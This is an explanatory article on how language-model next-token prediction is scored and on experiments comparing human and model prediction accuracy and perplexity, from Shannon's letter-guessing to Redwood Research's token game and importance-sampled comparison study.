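# Superhuman Next-Token Prediction and What It Implies About the Internal Algorithms of Language Models

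## What next-token prediction is and how it is scored

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each token that might come next in a text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do this task on a very large body of existing text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that these later stages do not affect the pretraining score.

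Base models predict the next token better than people do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that even small models, which write worse than people, beat human guessers on ordinary web text. Superhuman prediction here means higher accuracy or lower loss than people on the same text, and does not imply skill at writing or reasoning. The result is still odd, because people wrote the text. One might infer that the model must have absorbed the way people think, since human thinking produced the text, or that it must work by some foreign method, since it does what no person can do. Both inferences go from a score to a mechanism, so evaluating them requires knowing exactly what the score measures.

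### Tokens, probabilities and training

Before a model sees any text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278, and its tokens average 4.79 characters on web text, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). A common word is usually one token, and a rare surname may take three or four. Using pieces of words lets a single model handle every human language, formulae and computer code.

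At each position, the model produces a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, which gives every token a probability and sums to one. A good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but has to spread it over thousands of names after "My sister's name is".

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start at random. The training program feeds the model a passage, checks the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and computes a penalty that grows as those probabilities shrink. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of the token that came next lowers the total for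 the others. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was trained this way on up to nine trillion tokens. The penalty depends only on the output probabilities, so two models with quite different internals would receive the same score if their probabilities were identical.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer's attention part computes how much weight to give every earlier token and adds a weighted mix of their information to the token's vector. A feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. Attention never uses later tokens, so a token can't influence its own prediction. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry and rescales those numbers into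 probabilities for the next token. To write text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. A standard base model uses the same number of layers for easy and hard tokens, whereas a person can stop to think about a hard word.

### Four scores from one example

Suppose the text is "After dinner she washed the dishes." and the model is given the first three words. It predicts the remaining four tokens one at a time and receives the true token after each prediction. The probabilities below are invented.

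| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Model's top guess | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| washed | 0.10 | went (0.15) | 2.303 |
| the | 0.80 | the (0.80) | 0.223 |
| dishes | 0.50 | dishes (0.50) | 0.693 |
| . | 0.25 | and (0.40) | 1.386 |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top guess matches the actual next token. Here the model is right about "the" and "dishes" and wrong about the other two, so its top-1 accuracy is 50%.

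Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the true token. With natural logarithms, "washed" has a surprisal of −ln 0.10 = 2.303. A token given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, is the average surprisal. The four values sum to 4.605, so the loss is 1.151 per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the figures that AI companies publish are calculated the same way, by averaging the negative natural log of each target token's probability.

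Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.151 = 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among a little over three equally likely tokens. A predictor that assigned equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8.

Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which give surprisal in bits. One natural unit is about 1.44 bits, and raising 2 instead of e to the power of the loss in bits gives the same perplexity. Greene explains that a token's surprisal in bits is the least space a compression program using the model's probabilities would need to store it. The four tokens above would take about 6.6 bits. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent.

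Two models can have the same accuracy but different losses. Suppose a second model matches the one in the table except that it gives "washed" a probability of 0.01 and moves the difference to tokens far down its list. Its best guesses are unchanged, so its top-1 accuracy is still 50%, but its loss rises to 1.727 and its perplexity to 5.62. The loss on a token grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Top-1 accuracy is a cruder score, but it is much easier to measure in people, who can name one guess but cannot write out 50,000 probabilities.

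Losses per token are comparable only between predictors that use the same tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same passage into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. Scheibner and colleagues used four models with different tokenizers, so they converted their results to per-character values.

### Why the loss has an unknown floor

A perfect predictor would not have a loss of zero. Nobody could know in advance that she washed the dishes; she might have gone for a walk. To separate this kind of uncertainty from a model's own failings, Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a standard idealisation. For any context there is a true distribution P, the frequencies with which human writers would continue it, and the model has its own distribution Q. The expected loss at that point is the surprisal under Q, weighted by how often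 each token x really occurs:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

Now replace ln Q(x) with ln P(x) − ln [P(x)/Q(x)], which is the same quantity. The sum splits in two:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text and does not depend on the model. KL(P||Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using Q when the true distribution is P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relies on this property for its theory of how loss falls. The divergence is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1. Setting t = Q(x)/P(x) gives −KL(P||Q) ≤ Σ [Q(x) − P(x)], which cannot exceed zero because Q sums to one. So no predictor can get an expected loss below H(P).

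The same total loss can come from uncertainty in the text or from the model's errors. Suppose that half of all writers would continue a sentence with "sofa" and half with "couch", and that a model gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and no predictor could do better. Arora and Goyal give an example without this uncertainty, a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any reader asked who feared violence would answer the councilmen, so the entropy is zero. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators also has a loss of 0.693, but all of it is error.

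With real text, nobody can separate the excess from the rest of the loss using the loss alone, because nobody knows P. Almost any passage longer than a few words occurs only once, and its single continuation isn't enough to estimate how often each of the others would follow. Arora and Goyal conclude that any estimate of the excess requires human judgement as well as the corpus.

Researchers have tried to get at the floor indirectly. One method is to fit a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolate. For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022, Arora and Goyal give the fit as

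L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens this comes to 1.86, of which 1.61 would be entropy. On that reading the model is already close to perfect. But the reading assumes that an endlessly large model with endless data would learn the true distribution exactly, and the constant changes with the tokenizer and the training method.

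A more cautious method is to treat the lowest loss that any model has reached as an upper bound on the entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gets a bound of about 0.71 bits per byte for its texts this way. The true entropy could be well below that. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English from human guesses and took his results to suggest that it levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that their models' loss on web text was still falling at around 10,000 characters, though it seemed to plateau on poems. Their data also fit an old conjecture that the entropy per character approaches zero as a text gets longer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* instead starts from the hypothesis that it settles at a fixed value.

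The best losses are still falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the results do not transfer directly to prose. But they show that it would have been risky to take the slow progress of 2024 as a sign that the models were near the lowest achievable loss.

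We can tell which of two predictors is better without knowing the floor, H(P), or how far either predictor is from it. People who guess the next token also have some distribution, and their loss is also H(P) plus a divergence. When a model and a group of people predict the same tokens, H(P) is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. The difference measures how much closer the model's probabilities are to the true ones than the people's are.

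### Same answer, same form, same steps

Ann and Ben both add 38 and 47 and get 85, so their outputs match. Ann adds the units, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. Ben rounds 38 up to 40, adds 47 and subtracts 2. Their representations also match, because both hold the same information in a similar form, as decimal digits. Their algorithms don't match, because they followed different steps. Carla also gets 85, but she pictures the beads of an abacus, so her representation and algorithm both differ from theirs.

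The vision scientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of analysis for any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that implements them.

The three people's shared answer of 85 is almost no evidence about their methods, since 85 is correct and any sound method produces it. Similarly, two predictors that both come close to P will have similar outputs, whatever goes on inside them. A model that beats people must produce different outputs from theirs at least some of the time, or the scores would be equal. Superhuman prediction therefore rules out a complete output match, but it leaves open whether the representations and algorithms match. A model could find the right token by the steps a reader uses, with a far larger memory, or through statistics of phrasing that no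 reader keeps track of, and the loss would be the same.

Mistakes are more informative than correct answers. If Ann forgets to carry she gets 75, and if Ben forgets to take off the 2 he gets 87, so a page of their errors would reveal their methods. How long they take also helps, because Ann is quicker on 38 + 41, where she has nothing to carry, while Ben has just as much to do as before. With a language model, we can also record every number inside the network while it makes a prediction, change some of them, and see whether the prediction changes.

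## How often people guess the next token correctly

People correctly guess the next token of ordinary web text about 29% of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues measured this by having 60 people play a guessing game. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 56% on the same text. Researchers had compared people with language models at guessing whole words since the 1990s, and those older results help us judge how much of the 27-point gap comes from the game itself.

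### Guessing whole words

In the 1990s, researchers compared people with n-gram models, which count how often short runs of words occur in their training text and predict a word from the few words next to it. *A Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance using Missing-Word Tests* (Owens, OʼBoyle and colleagues, 1997) gave people and an n-gram model short fragments of text with one word missing, and asked each for a ranked list of completions. The model did almost as well as the people, especially at naming the exact word, although on average it could use at most half of the context. People did better on missing content words, such as nouns and verbs. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, eight people took part and named the exact word 26% of the time. But the participants could also see words after the gap, which next-token prediction doesn't allow.

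Seeing the words after a gap helps people a lot in guessing the missing word. Owens, Krüger and colleagues (1999), in *A Missing-Word Test Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance*, tested 48 people on 400 extracts, half from railway timetable enquiries and half from the Times and Sunday Times. Each person saw two words of context and guessed the missing word. After each wrong guess the computer showed more context, and for the sixth and last guess it showed the rest of the sentence and another sentence. By the last guess with only the preceding text, people had found 30% of the missing words. With text on both sides, they had found 56%. These totals count a word as found if any of the guesses was correct, so a single guess would probably have scored lower.

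The 1999 tests also show that people's advantage over the n-gram model came from using long contexts, which transformers can also use. Although the model only counted word sequences, when given just the two preceding words it found 24% of the missing words in the timetable enquiries and 16% in the newspapers, while people found 10.5% and 5%. Additional words barely helped the model, but people kept improving and overtook it at about six words of context.

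*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) compared people with the transformer GPT-2 at predicting the next word of a story, a 30-minute podcast episode of about 5,100 words. The researchers split the transcript into six segments and recruited 50 people online for each. Participants saw the last ten words, typed a guess at the next one, then saw the true word and went on. Those with later segments first listened to the story up to that point. After spelling mistakes were corrected, participants guessed 28% of the words correctly on average. Always guessing "the" would have scored 6%.

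GPT-2 scored 36%. Shlegeris and colleagues describe this as a win over an ensemble of 50 humans, but the human score of 28% is the average for individuals. An ensemble's guess would be the word its members chose most often, which can be right far more often than the average member. Suppose ten people guess at a word that turns out to be "camera". Four of them say "camera" and the other six each say something different. The average score on this word is 40%, but the ensemble's guess is correct.

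The most common guess among 50 people was about as accurate as GPT-2's top guess. Goldstein and colleagues report that both were right on 27.6% of the words, only the human guess on another 9.2%, and only GPT-2's on 8.4%. Adding these gives 36.8% for the group and 36.0% for GPT-2. The typical person scored eight percentage points lower than GPT-2.

The group and GPT-2 also made many of the same mistakes. Their top guesses matched on 49.1% of words. Both were right on 27.6% of words, so they agreed on the same wrong answer on 21.5%. Both were wrong on 54.7% of words, so when both failed, they gave the same wrong answer about two times in five. Some of this agreement must come from both falling back on very common words, which doesn't require any deep similarity. The share of people who guessed a word also correlated with the probability GPT-2 gave it, at 0.79 when GPT-2 had about 100 words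 of context but only 0.46 when it had two.

### The token game

Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict tokens, as language models do, in randomly chosen text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their website showed a player the text so far and asked for the single most likely next token, then revealed the true token and asked for the one after that. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality, and the lab paid them $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses. Players could not enter line breaks and some other invisible tokens, so the researchers excluded questions with those answers, which were 6.3% of the total.

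The players' mean accuracy was 29%, and the 38 who gave at least 50 answers averaged 30%. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, reached 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth as many weights, scored higher than every player. With this many guesses, the margin of error on the human average is about one percentage point, so luck can't explain the gap.

The numbers changed somewhat between versions. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the 2022 forum post in which the same researchers, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, first published the game, gives GPT-3's accuracy as 49%. One player beat Fairseq-125M, the smallest model in that post, but made only 70 guesses, and a score from so few guesses can easily be off by five points or more in either direction.

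A reader who tried the game for about 20 minutes scored around 20% and reported near misses, such as guessing "deserved" when the next word was "earned" and "drive" when it was "dedication". These guesses count as wrong for both people and models, so understanding what the author meant is not enough to score well.

### Tokens, test text and practice

The game used GPT-2's tokenizer, and the players had not studied how it splits words. Suppose it splits the surname "Kowalczyk" into "K", "owal" and "czyk". A player who has seen "K" and correctly thinks of the name still has to answer "owal", and gets no point for "ow". The website rejected guesses that weren't real tokens, but players still had to choose among the real ones. This is not a problem for a model, because its training text was split the same way.

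To see how much this mattered, Shlegeris and colleagues rescored people and models on whole words only. They kept a token if it consisted of a space followed by letters and the next token also began with a space. About 62% of the tokens passed, and the gap between people and models was considerably smaller on these. The researchers could not tell how much of the change was due to tokenization, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, and players may have tended to guess whole words anyway.

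The podcast experiment is a rough check, since participants guessed whole words and the researchers accepted misspellings. The average participant was eight points behind GPT-2, compared with 27 points behind GPT-3 in the token game. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the texts and models were different, but it would be unwise to assume that all 27 points reflect a difference in the ability to predict language.

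A second worry is that the models may have memorised some of the pages in the game. GPT-Neo and GPT-J's training data was the Pile, a large text collection that may include some of those pages. If memorisation explained their scores, the models should do better on passages from their training data than on passages held back from it. Shlegeris and colleagues tested this on the first 256 tokens of 1,024 random passages.

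| Model | Top-1 accuracy on training text | Top-1 accuracy on held-back text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the figures show no sign of a difference. This makes memorisation a poor explanation for the scores of the three models in the table, including the small one that beat every player. The test did not cover GPT-3, which had different training data.

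It is harder to rule out that people would score higher with more practice. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each scored 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%, no better than the average player. Shlegeris and colleagues estimate that this many guesses took roughly five hours, though elsewhere in the paper they mention one to two hours of practice. The differences among the seven mean little, because chance alone would spread the scores of equally good players over about that range at 500 guesses each. Each score also averages a player's early and late guesses, which would hide part of any improvement. Still, the results show that none of the seven became dramatically better within a few hours.

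The researchers also did not select anyone for skill at the game. Buck and colleagues respond that some of the scores came from Redwood staff and advisers who, they think, were strongly motivated to do well. That addresses the suspicion that the players were careless, but not their lack of practice. In the 2022 post, the researchers thought that some people could probably beat GPT-1 consistently with a bit more practice. In the revised paper, they allow that some might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-1. They still think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat substantially larger models.

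### Is the contest fair?

A reader commenting on the 2022 post pointed out that "superhuman" normally means better than the best people. When people call DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo superhuman, they are comparing it with the best players from a large population, who trained for years. Nobody has put that kind of effort into guessing tokens. In their reply, the authors agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people would get if the game were a competitive sport. They guessed that the best players would still be worse than GPT-3, but were unsure about GPT-2.

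Another commenter suggested that an easy way to find out would be to let people practise for a few days, measure how much each doubling of practice time adds to the score, and extrapolate. The seven long players provide the closest data to this, but they are far too few. If, for illustration, each doubling added three points, a player at 29% after 500 guesses would need nine doublings to match GPT-3, or 256,000 guesses in total. At 100 guesses an hour, the pace implied by the five-hour figure, this would take about 2,560 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. People do train that long for Go. A few hours of flat scores give no reason to expect such slow improvement, but they can't rule it out.

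A commenter in the same thread raised a more fundamental objection, that the game doesn't measure human prediction at all. The commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts incoming words, but that people have no direct access to those predictions. Players instead have to read a screen, deliberate, choose an answer and type it, in a task that is completely new to them. The commenter compared this to connecting GPT-3 to a robot body and a camera, making it play on the same website without further training, and concluding from its poor score that it can't predict text.

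Others replied that the same objection would apply to any contest between people and machines. AlphaGo never had to recognise a board through a camera or pick up a stone, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than people even though it can't read a sum off a page. The objector answered that arithmetic and Go matter in themselves, whereas guessing tokens matters only as a stand-in for the ability to use language. People in 2022 were clearly better than GPT-3 at reading, writing and mathematics. The objector argued that if those skills come from prediction, the brain's hidden predictions must be at least about as good as the model's.

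That last step is the weakest. As one reply pointed out, people may not do mathematics as a by-product of being very good at predicting internet text. The game also scores only the exact word, which people may be poor at guessing even if they are excellent at anticipating a writer's point.

The robot comparison is stronger, but how much it matters depends on what the result is used for. If the aim is to compare guesses, the model wins, because predictions that people can't report don't improve their guesses. But the 29% figure measures deliberate guessing by beginners, so other methods are needed to find out how well the brain predicts during normal reading.

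### Roger's correction and newer models

Fabien Roger, one of the experimenters, later reported in the forum thread what had changed during peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The reviewers had asked for more analysis, which led to the whole-word scores and the check for memorised text. Roger concluded that tokenization was a big reason for the players' low scores, that overlap with the training data probably had only a small effect, and that the original results were "slightly overstated". Roger described the project as three weeks' work by someone who was then a very inexperienced researcher.

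The correction mostly concerns the smallest models. Roger's sentence about GPT-2-small contains a confusing double negative, but in context it most likely means that he no longer considers that model clearly better than people. The revised paper is less cautious, since its discussion still says that people are worse than models of GPT-2-small's size (125 million weights). Roger remains confident in his main conclusion that people do much worse than even the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B. This claim is safer than the one about GPT-2-small's size because it is more likely to hold for players who know the tokenizer and have had time to practise.

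The models in the token game date from 2020 and 2021. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models can predict upcoming words much better than human readers, and that this has made them less useful for explaining how people read. The human score in the game depends only on the players and the text, so 29% remains a usable figure for beginners on OpenWebText. A new contest would need fresh text, because OpenWebText has been public since 2019 and developers have probably trained many newer models on pages from it.

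## How human perplexity is estimated

To calculate a person's perplexity, we need the probability they assigned to each correct next token. People can't state probabilities for a whole vocabulary, and asking only for the probability of the correct token would give the answer away. Researchers have therefore inferred people's probabilities from easier tasks, such as guessing letters, betting on letters and comparing two tokens at a time.

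### Guessing and betting on letters

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) made the problem smaller by using letters, which leaves only 27 options, the 26 letters and the space. A player reads a passage up to some point and guesses the next letter or space until one guess is correct, without stating any probabilities. In one run of 102 letters and spaces, the player needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for eight, and more than five for another eight.

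Shannon wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, and used people as a substitute for one. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter H lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Guess counts give only bounds on entropy because different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same counts. Suppose a perfect predictor needs one guess for 75% of letters and two for the rest. If there are always two possible letters, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter, the upper bound. If instead half of the letters are certain and the other half are a coin flip between two options, the entropy is 0.5 bits per letter, the lower bound. As Mahoney points out, the lower bound would be the true entropy only if all the possible next letters were equally likely at every position, which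 is obviously not the case.

For the main estimate, Shannon used 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. With 100 letters of context, the player guessed 80 of the 100 next letters on the first try, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These numbers are rough. In theory, the upper bound can't rise as the player sees more context, but in Shannon's data it rose from 1.7 bits with 13 known letters to 2.1 with 14. Mahoney smoothed the same counts differently and got an upper bound of 1.43.

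The upper bound is valid however badly the player guesses. It equals the loss of a predictor that takes the player's ranking and always gives the first choice a probability of q₁, the second q₂, and so on. The player doesn't have to estimate probabilities, because the experimenter calculates them afterwards. Shannon proved the lower bound only for a perfect predictor, but concluded from rough calculations that it was loose enough to make up for human mistakes.

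At 4.5 characters per token, Shannon's range would be a perplexity of about 6.5 to 58 per token. This range can't serve as a human score on web text, because it estimates the entropy of English and the text in his game had no capitals, digits or punctuation.

In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter. Before each letter, the player divides all of their capital among the symbols in any proportions, and only the stake on the correct symbol pays out (Debowski, 2018), at odds of 27 for 1 (Tune, *Information Theory*, 2013). A player who sees a Q, stakes 90% on U and is right therefore multiplies their capital by 27 × 0.9 = 24.3. The estimated loss per letter is log₂ 27 minus the average growth in log₂ of the capital. For this one bet, the loss is 4.755 − 4.603 = 0.152 bits, the surprisal of an event with a probability of 0.9.

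The betting method measures the player's own loss if the stakes match the player's beliefs. A badly calibrated player, whose confidence doesn't match how often they are right, has a higher loss. A player who stakes nothing on the letter that comes next goes bankrupt, which corresponds to an infinite loss. Over a long text, the loss can't fall below the entropy, so this method also gives an upper bound on the entropy.

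Cover and King used the same book as Shannon, a biography by Malone. Debowski reports 1.25 bits per letter for the players' combined bets, and Tune gives 1.34 for the same book. Both figures are close to Shannon's upper bound of 1.3. But Teahan and Cleary (1996) warn that Shannon's results are valid only if the text was representative and large enough, and both experiments relied on this one biography.

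### From comparisons to a probability

Dividing a stake among 27 symbols is slow, and dividing it among 50,000 tokens is hopeless. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed people a passage and two tokens, x and y, and asked how likely it was that x came next, given that one of the two did. An answer of two thirds means that the person considers x twice as likely as y. If h(x|c) is the probability the person gives to x after the context c, the answer reveals the ratio

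r(x, y|c) = h(x|c) / h(y|c)

Let y be the true token. Because a person's probabilities sum to one, the ratios for all the tokens in the vocabulary determine h(y|c):

h(y|c) = 1 / Σ r(x, y|c)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "dishes", "floor" and "dog", and the true next token was "dishes". If a person thought "floor" was half as likely as "dishes" and "dog" a tenth as likely, the three tokens' likelihoods relative to "dishes" would be 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 1.6. The person's probability for "dishes" would then be 1/1.6, or 0.625.

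With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions for a single position, and most of the ratios would be close to zero because few tokens fit any given context. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, with GPT-2-small proposing the alternatives. Each token x is drawn with the probability g(x|c) that GPT-2-small gives it. This produces plausible tokens, but those to which the model gives higher probability come up more often. To correct for this, the researchers divide each ratio by g(x|c), so a token that comes up four times as often counts a quarter as much each time.

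The researchers also multiply each term by g(y|c), the model's probability for the true token. This gives the person's probability relative to the model's:

h(y|c) / g(y|c) ≈ 1 / [average of r(x, y|c) × g(y|c)/g(x|c)]

In an invented example, the text is "On Sundays they drink tea", and GPT-2-small gives "tea" a probability of 0.2. The program draws three tokens, "coffee", "tea" and "wine". The player considers "coffee" twice as likely as "tea", and "wine" as likely as "tea". When the program draws the true token, here "tea", the website records a ratio of 1 without asking the player.

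| Token drawn | Model's probability | Player's ratio to "tea" | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.4 | 2 | 2 × 0.2/0.4 = 1 |
| tea | 0.2 | 1 | 1 × 0.2/0.2 = 1 |
| wine | 0.1 | 1 | 1 × 0.2/0.1 = 2 |

The average of the weighted terms is 4/3, so the player's probability for "tea" is three quarters of the model's, or 0.15. The player's surprisal is 1.90 nats and the model's is 1.61 nats, a difference of 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits. Averaging this difference over many contexts gives the gap between the human loss and the model's loss. Adding the model's loss, which is known exactly, gives the human loss, and the exponential of the human loss in nats is the human perplexity.

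Measuring a player's probabilities relative to GPT-2-small's makes the estimate less noisy. If a player gave every token the same probability as GPT-2-small, each weighted term would equal 1 whichever tokens the program drew, and a single comparison would be enough. The further the player's probabilities are from the model's, the more the result depends on which tokens the program draws.

### A score that rewards honest ratios

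Players knew that one of the two tokens was real and that a language model had generated the other, which gave a clever player a reason not to report the ratio they believed. Suppose a player gives "coffee" a probability of 0.30 and "tea" 0.15, and knows that GPT-2-small gives them 0.4 and 0.2. The chance that "coffee" is real and "tea" generated is proportional to 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06. The player's best estimate that "coffee" is the real token is therefore 50%, even though they consider it twice as likely as "tea" to follow. A player who thought GPT-2-small was a perfect predictor would answer 50% to every question, and the answers would contain no information about the ratios.

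Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this by changing the score. If a player gives x a probability of p, the score is g(x|c) ln p when x turns out to be the real token, and g(y|c) ln(1 − p) when y does. Leaving out the context to save space, the player's expected score is proportional to

h(x)g(y) × g(x) ln p + h(y)g(x) × g(y) ln(1 − p)

Both terms contain g(x)g(y), so this product has no effect on the best choice of p. The remaining expression, h(x) ln p + h(y) ln(1 − p), is highest when h(x)/p = h(y)/(1 − p). This gives p = h(x)/[h(x) + h(y)], or two thirds in the example. The player doesn't need to know the model's probabilities, because their beliefs about them cancel in the same way.

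The website rescaled the score so that an answer of 50% earned zero points. It also advised players to act as if the wrong token had been drawn uniformly at random, and not to overthink it.

This scoring rule works in theory, but it gives players little reason to take care with rare tokens. The points at stake are proportional to g(x)g(y), so a comparison with a token to which GPT-2-small assigns a very low probability hardly affects the score. Yet the ratios for those tokens get the largest weights in the estimate of human loss. Shlegeris and colleagues call the assumption that people play optimally "questionable", and report that some players found the scoring system hard to understand. Participants also received a fixed $15 for 120 rounds, which took about half an hour, regardless of their score.

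### What the comparisons showed

The study had 54 participants, who were again lab staff and members of the Bountied Rationality group. They read up to 120 tokens of OpenWebText and chose one of 11 answers: 99%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% and 1%. One passage, from a news story about Maggie Valley in North Carolina, broke off at "The marketing director for the", and the options were "Prairie" and "Hay". To see why "Hay" was plausible, a player had to recognise it as the possible start of Haywood, the county that contains Maggie Valley.

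The questions covered 120 contexts, split into a set of 40 and a set of 80. Nineteen people completed the first set and 11 completed the second, which gives 19 × 40 + 11 × 80 = 1,640 comparisons. The estimate therefore uses comparisons from at most 30 of the 54 participants.

Shlegeris and colleagues applied the same estimator to GPT-2-medium, which has 345 million weights, and to a minimal two-layer model with 14 million weights that they trained. In their chart of the results, human perplexity is higher than that of GPT-2-small and GPT-2-medium. They describe the differences between people and models as much larger than 0.5 bits of loss. A difference of 0.5 bits would make human perplexity about 1.4 times the model's.

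The researchers then repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out a random half of the participants each time. Human perplexity stayed above the models', so a few poor players can't explain the result. Human perplexity also stayed higher when they kept only the 84 contexts in which the true token was a word. In the top-1 game, a similar filter had considerably narrowed the gap between humans and models.

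### Errors in both directions

The estimator tends to overstate how well people predict. Suppose a player considers some token just as likely as the true one, but GPT-2-small gives it a probability of only 0.001. If the model gives the true token 0.2, the weighted term for this comparison is 200. The program draws such a token only about once in a thousand attempts, so a sample of ten or twenty will almost always miss it. The average is then too low, which makes the estimate of the player's probability for the true token too high.

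To measure how much this understates loss, Shlegeris and colleagues used language models as players because their true losses are known. They tested 1,000 contexts, with GPT-2-small again proposing the alternatives. The 14-million-weight model has a true loss 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2-small's, and with about 40 samples per context the estimator understated its loss by at most 0.5 bits. The human data had only 11 or 19 comparisons per context, so the estimator could understate people's loss by more. Correcting this error would widen the gap between people and GPT-2-small, whose own loss is unaffected.

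Poor calibration has the opposite effect, which can be very large. Suppose a player makes ten comparisons in one context, and nine have a weighted term of 1. In the tenth, the model gives both tokens the same probability, and the player picks the wrong one. If the player was 90% confident, the ratio is 9, the average is 1.8, and the player scores 0.85 bits worse than the model. If the player was 99% confident, the ratio is 99, the average is 10.8, and the gap is 3.4 bits. Choosing 99% instead of 90% in that one comparison adds more than 2.5 bits. Most people have little practice at distinguishing 90% from 99% confidence, which language models learn to do in training.

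The method also treats all players as if they shared one set of probabilities. If one player gives x 90% and another gives it 10%, their ratios are 9 and 1/9. These answers are exact opposites, but their average ratio is 4.6, as if the pair strongly favoured the wrong token. Disagreement among players therefore raises the estimate of human loss.

The 11 permitted answers also distort the result. A player who thinks the true token is 10,000 times as likely as the alternative can't enter anything stronger than 99%, which is a ratio of 99 to 1. If the true token has a model probability of 0.2 and the alternative 0.001, the weighted term should be 0.02 but comes out as about 2. To test this, the researchers rounded the models' answers to the same 11 options, then rounded both the models' and the people's answers more coarsely. Coarser rounding made the models' perplexity much worse but barely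 changed the human figure. This suggests that people's answers contained little fine detail, so more options might not have helped them much.

Memorised text may also have helped the models, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-2's training data contained. The check on GPT-Neo and GPT-J is less reassuring for perplexity than for accuracy. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of 22.8 on passages from its training data and 29.3 on held-back passages, and the two larger models also did worse on the held-back text. However, the margin of error on the 29.3 is about 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers note that the perplexities on their chart are close to these held-back values and consider large errors in the models' scores unlikely.

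The experiment gives good evidence that people are worse than GPT-2-small at putting calibrated probabilities on pairs of tokens, which is how Shlegeris and colleagues summarize it. It is weaker evidence about how much people know about upcoming text, because nobody has separated out the loss caused by misjudged confidence. It should be possible to remove some of that loss by checking how often players were right when they answered 90%, for example, and using that share instead. Shannon's upper bound does something similar by taking its probabilities from the guess counts.

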